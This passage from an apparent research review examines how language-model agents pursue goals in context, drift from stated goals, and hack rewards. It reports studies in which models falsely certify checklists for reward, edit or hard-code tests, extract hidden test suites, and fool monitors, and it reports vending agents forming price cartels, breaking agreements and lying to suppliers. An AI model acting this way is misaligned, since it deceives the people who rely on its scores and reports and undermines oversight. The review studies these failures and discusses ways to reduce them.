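A decisive test would apply the controls of Kwon and colleagues to the tasks and models of Song and colleagues. The experimenters would run the loop with true rewards, save the full context after 10, 25 and 50 rounds, and make four copies of each saved context, differing only in the rewards. One copy would keep the true rewards, another would reverse them, a third would shuffle them randomly among the attempts, and the last would have none. Shuffling avoids the problem with zeros because the record keeps the same number of successes.

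The model would write many next attempts from each copy. The experimenters would measure the quality of these attempts independently of the reward in the prompt, and would compare the averages rather than the running maximum. Attempts written from an empty context would provide the baseline.

If the rewards cause the improvement, the copies with true rewards should give the best next attempts, and their lead should grow between round 10 and round 50. If imitation causes it instead, they should have no lead. Both could also contribute, in which case the copy without rewards would keep part of the gain, true rewards would add the rest, and the experiment would measure each part.

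The test should use tasks where a model cannot judge its own attempts. The abstracts of unseen papers would suit this well, with a fixed length for every draft. The test would also need more tasks than either group used. Judging by the spread of the ScienceWorld results, reliably detecting a five-point difference between true and missing rewards would take about 230 tasks instead of 40. Running the test on a small and a large model from the same family could also show whether models start to follow rewards as they get larger, as they seem to do with reversed labels.

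## Goals stated in words and how well models keep to them

Most people who use a language model describe what they want instead of giving it scores, and the model has to work out which actions would serve that goal. It learns to do this in training, when developers fine-tune it on requests paired with good responses and usually reward it for responses that people prefer. The tendency to follow instructions is therefore already in the weights, and the context only specifies which goal to serve.

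A stated goal can change a model's first action. A model told to minimise a portfolio's carbon emissions, for example, can buy shares in a solar company straight away. The recurrent network of Wang and colleagues had to guess on its first pull of a bandit and could improve only as rewards came in. A model can also keep to a stated goal without getting better over time. Researchers have instead measured how much of its ability a model uses to pursue the goal, and whether it still pursues the goal after a long stretch of other text.

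### Ability and its use

A model that misses a stated goal may lack the ability to reach it, or may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing a model's return with the return it could get by using its abilities fully. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

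Here $J$ is the model's average return, $J_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from random actions, and $J_{\text{full}}$ is the highest average return that any policy with the model's level of ability could get. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than random actions.

To estimate the maximum, the researchers split each task into parts. In one task, the model has three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It may measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to report the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes the same errors and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

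With four blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make a tower of 17 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.3 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16.3 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.72. A model that measures poorly even when measuring is its only task can still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the tower task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to full goal-directedness that the data could not rule it out, and the others fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. For blocks of 10 and 9 cm, measuring each once gives the wrong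 order 23% of the time, while averaging nine measurements of each gives the wrong order about 1% of the time. Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma between knowing what to do and doing it.

Another task asked the models to choose an arrangement of blocks and then build it, despite random disturbances. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness, so their failures came mostly from limited ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the other models on the whole task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

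Long contexts do not fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the parts of the task one at a time, even though that single context was at least as long. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance only a little, leaving it far below what its measuring ability allowed.

The method assumes that models try hard on the small tests. If a model made less effort there too, the method would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. A low goal-directedness score may also reflect a competing goal from training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*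 (2026) found that irrelevant cues resembling goals affected the behaviour of an agent navigating a grid, although the agent handled intermediate goals well.

### Pressure to abandon the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested how models behave when material in the context conflicts with their goal. The model manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, one trading quarter per step. Its system prompt (the developer's opening instructions) tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and each available stock serves one of these goals. The model then receives stakeholder emails and news articles that push for the opposite goal but never order it to switch.

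The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$\text{Drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the model invests in line with its goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is that share under pressure. A model that invests 90% of its budget in profitable stocks in the baseline run and 30% under pressure scores 0.6.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. With profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt described the goal as the model's only one and instructed it to ignore the other completely.

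Much of the drift under the plain prompt may therefore have arisen because the goal was open to interpretation. A fund manager asked to maximise profits might reasonably give some weight to stakeholders' complaints. The messages also worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models, so the stated goal was partly competing with goals already in the weights.

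In a harder version, the model first had to pursue the opposite goal for up to 64 steps as a means to its own, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after more than 90,000 tokens. Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All these runs used the sterner prompt, so Sonnet's results cannot be assumed to hold for a prompt that merely states the goal.

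When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that models imitate the behaviour in their context, as Kwon and colleagues found with scored attempts. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model that copies random strings stops using the trading tools and so counts as fully drifted, even though it has not adopted the other goal.

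### Drift taken over from another model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025. They used profit as the goal and made the stern prompt even more explicit. Over 30 steps under pressure, the newer models showed no drift beyond minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers tried three other ways to make the newer models drift from their goal. They had each model take over for ten steps after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. They also rewrote the goal in the system prompt after the model itself had traded for 15 steps. In a third test, the user asked for low emissions immediately after the system prompt had set profit as the goal.

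| Model | After taking over a drifted run | After its goal was rewritten | When the user asked for the other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept to the system goal | Adopted the new goal | Kept to the system goal in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted | Adopted the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Identified the goal but pursued it incompletely | Adopted the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
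| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted somewhat | Kept to the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Identified the goal but pursued it incompletely | Usually adopted the new goal | Followed the system goal more often than without reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Kept to the old goal | Second only to the GPT models in keeping to the system goal |

Qwen3 ranked high at obeying the system prompt when the user openly contradicted it, but was among the worst at keeping to its instructions when the record of past actions went against them. These therefore seem to be separate abilities.

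Some of the drift came from models not selling the wrong stocks. Menon and colleagues scored the stocks a model held, so a model that inherited a portfolio with 80% in the wrong stocks started with a score of 0.8, however well it invested new money. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. All the takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so the results may depend on its content.

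Taking over a drifted run caused less drift in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3 still strayed noticeably from the stated goal. That goal was to treat insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A model with low drift in this test therefore leaves sicker patients waiting, as its prompt instructs.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a related problem, that the company's earlier models sometimes mistook a user's steering messages for a new goal, and states that Astra keeps the overall task in view. This is a developer's claim about its own model, and the trading test has not confirmed it.

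### A year of running a vending machine

Unlike the trading task, which offers a choice between two goals, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model one numerical goal. The model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees, and a run takes many millions of tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

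In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier averaged just over $8,000 from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average.

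These balances do not show whether a model improves during the year. A business that starts with $500 and makes $41 every day ends with about $15,500 even if its owner learns nothing. Learning should make the daily profit rise, but so could having more money to spend on stock. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to give the model the same stock and cash with and without its sales records, and compare what it earned next.

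In some early runs, models did worse as they went on. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business, and later sent an angry email about fees charged after it thought the business had closed. Its mistaken beliefs stayed in the context and shaped what it did next. Flexible reasoning also doesn't necessarily help on long tasks. In *AutoVend* (2026), which has a network of machines and a shared warehouse, four of five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based program for managing stock.

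The profit goal often conflicted with honesty and fair dealing, especially when several models competed at the same location. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of water to $3 and steered its rivals to expensive suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechFeed, also relaying TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented competing bids when negotiating with suppliers.

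Other models behaved differently with the same goal. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and formed fewer cartels. Its recorded reasoning referred mainly to the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had referred to ethics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, again lied to a supplier and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. High profits may not require such tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, but the claim comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who is not a neutral source.

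Because the goal was the same, the differences in conduct probably come largely from training. A model may also treat lying as acceptable if it recognises that the customers and suppliers are simulated. A Claude agent running a real vending machine in Anthropic's office made the opposite mistake. Employees talked it into steep discounts and it lost money at first, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Its trained habit of pleasing the person in the conversation seems to have outweighed its stated goal of making a profit.

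### What an outer program adds

A language model that acts over many steps depends on ordinary code that builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. A harness can also optimize for a numerical goal itself by scoring the model's proposals, keeping the best and putting them into the next prompt.

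In 2023, Yang and colleagues used such a loop in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* to find better prompts. The program gave the model earlier prompts with their accuracy on a set of problems, then tested the new prompts the model proposed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies a similar loop to code. It keeps a database of programs, uses language models to edit promising ones, and tests each new version with an automatic evaluator.

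Such a loop can make steady progress even if the model learns nothing. Suppose that every edit is equally likely to raise a program's score by one point or lower it by one. If the harness requests eight edits per round and keeps the best version so far, it gains a point in 255 rounds out of 256 on average, or nearly 20 points in 20 rounds. The best of 160 separate edits to the original program would gain only one point. On average, the model's edits leave the score unchanged in every round, so the progress comes from selection and feedback.

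The frozen model determines how often an edit helps. If only one edit in a thousand raised the score by a point, the same 20 rounds would gain about 0.16 points on average. A model that knows a lot about programming can make useful edits far more often than random changes. Without that knowledge, the harness would have few improvements to select.

AlphaEvolve's results got worse when its developers kept giving the models the original program instead of improved versions, and also when they used only a smaller language model. Neither test shows whether the model learns from the scores in its prompt. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by hiding the scores while still listing the earlier prompts from worst to best. The new prompts were less accurate, which suggests that the model made some use of the scores. The order still showed which prompts were best, so the comparison probably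 understates how much the model gained from information about their quality.

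## Reward hacking without training

A loop that raises a score is useful only if the score measures what users want. The score usually comes from something easier than asking them, such as a set of tests or a second language model acting as judge. This substitute score is the proxy reward, and the measure of what users want is the true reward. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model with fixed weights raises its proxy reward over repeated rounds of feedback while the true reward stays flat or falls.

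### A widening gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's average proxy reward and $J(\pi)$ for its average true reward, and takes the difference between them:

$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Subtracting the starting gap $g(\pi_0)$ separates an error that was there from the beginning from one that the loop has added. Suppose a model revises an essay for four rounds. It sees a judge's score out of 10 after each round, and human readers later score the same drafts:

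| Round | Judge's score | Readers' score | Gap | Growth since round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The gap in round 1 is harmless, because a judge that adds half a point to every essay still ranks the essays correctly. The second draft is a real improvement. After that, the judge's score keeps rising while the readers' score stays flat and then falls, which is reward hacking. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would keep the fourth draft, although the readers preferred the second and third.

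However, the gap can widen without hacking. If the judge's score rose two points for every point of real improvement, the gap would widen as the essays got better, but the highest-scoring essay would still be the best one. Wahi therefore recommends reporting the proxy and true rewards as well as the gap.

Reward hacking is different from harmful side effects. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its definition of reward hacking, which compares one reward with its proxy, with work by a different group led by Alexander Pan. That group studied feedback loops in which tweets became more toxic as a model refined them for engagement. The toxicity is a side effect if the user wants only engagement, which the score measures accurately, but it is reward hacking if the user also wants the tweets not to be toxic, because engagement is then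 only a proxy.

Even a clear case of hacking does not show that the model learned anything from its context. The model may game a test on its first attempt because it learned to do so during training. The program around the model can also produce the gap by itself. Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that gets it a perfect score from the judge, and no other answer gets a perfect score. A program that keeps the best-scored of five answers will pick a flawed one about 5% of the time. With 50 answers, the rate rises to about 40%, although the model has not changed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which this kind of selection lowered the true reward.

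### Essays refined against a model judge

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, gave an overall score from 1 to 10, and suggested changes. Another copy of the same model rewrote the essay, and the two repeated these steps for five rounds. The researchers tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

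They also hired 23 human graders with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each draft with the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one draft from the same series of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten ones much higher. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less, and the human scores for its later drafts rose.

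How far the judge's scores diverged from the human scores also depended on how much context the judge and the writer shared. Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, the scores clearly diverged when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies of one model with the same context make the same mistakes, so the judge approves of the writer's errors.

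But the model's own preferences do not fully explain the gap. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the conversation must have changed how the judge scored. Perhaps a judge that has asked for changes raises its score when it sees that the writer has made them, whether or not they helped. That would explain the inflation even if the writer had no skill at pursuing a score. It would not explain why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the writer saw one, but with only 23 essays in each setting, a real gap could have gone undetected.

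The study also doesn't show what the writer responded to, because it received scores and written suggestions together. Unlike Kwon and colleagues, who worked with programs, the researchers did not give it false scores. The essays might have declined in the last round simply because a weak model had rewritten them five times.

### A strategy found through feedback

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) looked for gaming that models almost never show on a first attempt. They used five tasks from earlier work by Denison and colleagues, ranging from agreeing with a user's opinions to editing the code that computes the model's reward. In the task they studied most closely, the model reports whether a team has completed a safety-style checklist before an expensive experiment. Some items are unfinished, but an honest report earns a reward of −1 and a false report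 of completion earns 1.

After a low reward, the program prompts the model to reflect on how it could do better, and the model tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,240 single tries. With feedback and reflection, it did so in about 2% of 512 runs. The researchers also tested gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, and the highest rate was 97%.

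More tries give a model more chances, so repetition alone might explain the 2%. If each try had an independent 0.2% chance of success, ten tries would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{10} \approx 2\%.$$

But at a 0.2% chance per try, gpt-4o-mini should have gamed the task about 20 times in its 10,240 single tries, and it never did. With zero successes in that many tries, the chance is at most about 0.03% per try, at 95% confidence. Ten independent tries would then succeed in at most 0.3% of runs, or one or two runs out of 512 instead of about ten.

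Repeated tries alone also cannot explain the results for the other models. The rate of gaming in a single try was 0.2% for gpt-4o and 1.1% for o1-mini. Even at o1-mini's rate, ten independent tries would lead to gaming only about 10% of the time. Reaching 97% would require a 30% chance per try, so something in the context must have made gaming more likely.

It is less clear that the models searched for an exploit. The checklist task allows only two reports, and the honest one has just earned a low reward, so a model that changes its answer after a bad score will give the false one. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that in every task, gaming was the only way to earn a high reward. In ordinary work, a model can usually also raise its score by doing the job better. The results are good evidence that feedback can make a model abandon an honest answer, but they do not show how often it would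 do so if honest improvement were possible.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the reward. Asking the model to reflect on how to improve already implies that something was wrong, and the researchers did not test that request with the reward missing or reversed. Some of the false reports may also have been muddled attempts to help, since in some cases the model tried to complete the unfinished items itself, although the prompt had said that it was too late.

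The researchers tested gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini on all five tasks. Neither edited its reward function without fine-tuning. Gpt-4o-mini did so in rare cases, but only after fine-tuning on its own successful gaming had changed its weights.

### Cheating that needs little feedback

Much of the gaming by newer models seems to come from training. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured gaming by altering the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, if the correct result of a counting function is 2, the altered test expects 3. The prompt tells the model to follow the written description, so a solution can pass the tests only by violating that description.

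GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one version of SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, but only 2.9% in the corresponding version of LiveCodeBench, which uses self-contained puzzles. Some models mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded.

The researchers then compared one submission with up to ten submissions and feedback after each failure. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests was 33% with one submission and 38% with several. Most of the cheating therefore did not depend on repeated submissions. It may still have depended partly on feedback, because the agents could run code and open the tests before submitting.

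By contrast, gpt-4o-mini sometimes gamed the checklist task, but only with feedback and reflection. A habit learned in training can therefore explain a high rate of cheating on a first attempt, but a large rise over rounds has to be explained by something in the context. Developers who test only single attempts would find the habit but could miss the strategy that appears after feedback.

### Passing the visible tests

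An impossible test catches only deliberate violations. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used a broader measure on tasks with an honest solution. They gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small parser to an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The agents can see one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

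$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

In one database, for instance, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points, because the parts failed when a query needed them together.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so the visible score hid large differences in quality. The gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests. Program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation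 in the gap.

In the most blatant exploit, the agent's compiler was just a 2,900-line table of correct outputs for the visible test programs, which the agent had worked out in advance. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The frozen model produced both, and the search program around it selected the table as the final product because of its higher visible score.

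Such exploits were rare, and the more common failures, like the database, may not involve gaming. A programmer who honestly tries to build a database but lacks the skill will also pass the simple tests and fail the complicated ones. Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, so their figures mix gaming with lack of ability. They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision and that had not been optimised for SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, a problem its developers' tests had not covered.

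This mixture probably explains why weaker models had larger gaps on SpecBench, while more capable models generally cheated more on the impossible tests. More capable models are better at building systems that work outside the visible tests, but also at finding ways to pass tests that should be impossible.

### Faster parts and slower gains

The SpecBench paper's appendix contains an earlier study of agents that repeatedly edit code to raise a numerical score. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked for up to 100 steps on 43 kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) and ten algorithm problems. For a kernel, the visible score was its speed when run alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. For the algorithm problems, the agents saw results on a few cases, and the hidden score came from the full set.

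Zhao and colleagues counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations. For the kernels, the gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

These rates probably overstate how often an agent exploited a flaw. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole run speeds up by only about 0.7%. Small fluctuations in timing could hide that gain, and the kernel would then count as a hack even though it works correctly. Such a gain is still nearly useless to a developer who wants faster training, so the proxy is misleading whether or not the agent exploited a flaw.

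The growth over 100 steps also comes partly from how hacks are counted. An optimisation can count as a hack only after its visible score improves, and more optimisations reach that point in 100 steps than in ten. The gap would therefore grow even if the same share of visible gains carried over at every step. To show that later steps are worse, the researchers would have to report that share separately for early and late gains.

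### When cheating changes the measurement

Gaming also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. The estimate of the horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

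| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Each way of handling a cheating attempt distorts the result. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for the exploit, and discarding it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours, but METR considers none of the three figures robust.

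METR does not say how much of the cheating came from training and how much from feedback within a task. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite, which was then in its context and could be used in later submissions. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

### What reduces the gap

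The most direct remedy is to restrict the model's access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions. Cheating fell partly because a model can hardly write special code for a test it has not seen. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the ordinary versions. This read-only access reduced cheating mainly in models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheat by editing tests, because a model that can read a test can still write code that recognises it.

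Hidden tests also have to be inaccessible to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions to METR were designed to extract the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found stored answers in their own workspace. Those runs reported 100% on all six sets of tasks, while runs without access to the answers scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

Zhong and colleagues also measured several cheaper changes, all on tasks with contradictory tests:

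| Change | Models and tasks | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submission instead of up to ten | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

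The option to stop worked much better than reducing the number of submissions, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It gives the model an acceptable way to end a task that it cannot complete honestly, which the checklist experiment did not offer. The strict prompt's effect resembles that in the trading experiments, where drift nearly disappeared once the prompt ruled out the competing goal. But GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time on the more complicated tasks.

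Adding more visible tests has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. An agent can use better tests to find out what is missing, but it still has to be able to build it.

For written work, the score usually comes from another language model. The essay experiment suggests having this judge score each draft without seeing the history. With GPT-3.5, this kept the scores close to human ones. But hiding the history does not remove any blind spots the judge has even without it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer accepted plausible wrong answers, and that stronger judges and groups of judges did not remove the problem. The rate of false acceptances fell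 from 71.9% to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. That experiment trained the models against the judge, so the effect may differ for a frozen model. The method also suits questions with a definite answer better than essays.

Tuning the judge to agree with people is less dependable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's prompt reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 cases used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. A program that revises prompts can exploit such a judge without any change in the model's weights. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. Because the program reuses the prompt, the trick affects every later task.

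A model can sometimes repair the scoring rules itself. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) added a line to a writing rubric that promised the maximum score for including an irrelevant word. On average, five models included the word in 59% of their first answers. Telling them not to game the rubric lowered this to about 42%. In Gallego's method, the model answers and critiques its answer under the flawed rubric, then rewrites the rubric and answers again. This lowered the rate to 3.2%, and writing quality stayed the same or improved. However, a planted line is much easier to spot than a missing requirement, and the experiment tested one correction rather than many rounds under pressure to raise a score.

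Self-criticism was less reliable in the optimisation study. At certain points, the agent reviewed its earlier edits and scores for signs of reward hacking, and its warnings went into later prompts. These are the resulting shares of optimisations that improved only the visible score:

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
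| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this, so at least part of the difference may be chance. Reviewing every improvement was associated with less hacking on kernels but more on the algorithms. The reviews did not change the score that the search program used, so a solution that exploited that score could still rank highest.

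An outside monitor can also miss cheating, even though it does not depend on the agent's view of its own work. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to identify cheating in transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one transcript, the monitor accepted the claim that a wrong result was necessary for compatibility with older software.

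Using fewer rounds helps to the extent that later rounds add little. The single-submission rule lowered cheating by 5 points, but it also lowered the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 83% to 80%. In the GPT-3.5 essays, human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few, so stopping earlier would have lost little quality. When a program selects among independent answers, it can consider fewer of them or favour high scores less strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* found that favouring high scores less strongly, by a well-chosen amount, kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the later decline. But in some cases selection lowered the true reward from the start, and choosing an answer at random was best. A developer who watches only the proxy cannot distinguish these cases or find the right place to stop,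 because the proxy rises in all of them.

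## Whether a reward in the context becomes the model's own objective

A frozen model that rewrites a test to get a better score behaves as if it wanted the score. On one reading, the model's objective is set by its weights and stays the same. That objective may be to predict what a learning agent would do next, or to do what the prompt asks, and the rewards in the context are only evidence about how to do that. On another reading, the context gives the model a new objective, which it pursues until the context changes.

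The two readings predict different behavior when a higher reward no longer means better performance on the task. A model that treats the score as evidence should ignore it after learning that the scorer is broken, while one that has adopted the score as its objective would keep raising it.

### A fixed objective and a changing belief

The first reading has an exact form, the Bayes-adaptive decision process. The agent faces a task $M$ drawn from a known distribution, but does not know which task it has drawn. It keeps a belief $b_t(M)$, the probability of each task given the record so far. If action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ brings reward $r_t$ and leads to state $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

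$$b_{t+1}(M) \propto b_t(M)\,P_M(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The state and the belief together then serve as the state of one larger task whose rules the agent knows completely. The best policy for that task satisfies

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}_{M\sim b}\big[\,r + V_{t+1}(s',b')\,\big],$$

where $V_t(s,b)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards, and $s'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief. The agent maximises the same expected return at the first step and at the hundredth, and only $b$ changes. The best policy therefore explores whenever a better belief is worth the cost, and RL² trains a network towards it.

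Suppose a room has a left cell and a right cell, and each is equally likely to be the goal. Visiting the goal earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and visiting the other cell earns the same reward with probability 0.2. The agent visits the left cell and earns 1, which raises its belief that the goal is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8. Its expected reward for going left again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.32 for going right, so it goes left.

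### The same choices from changed values

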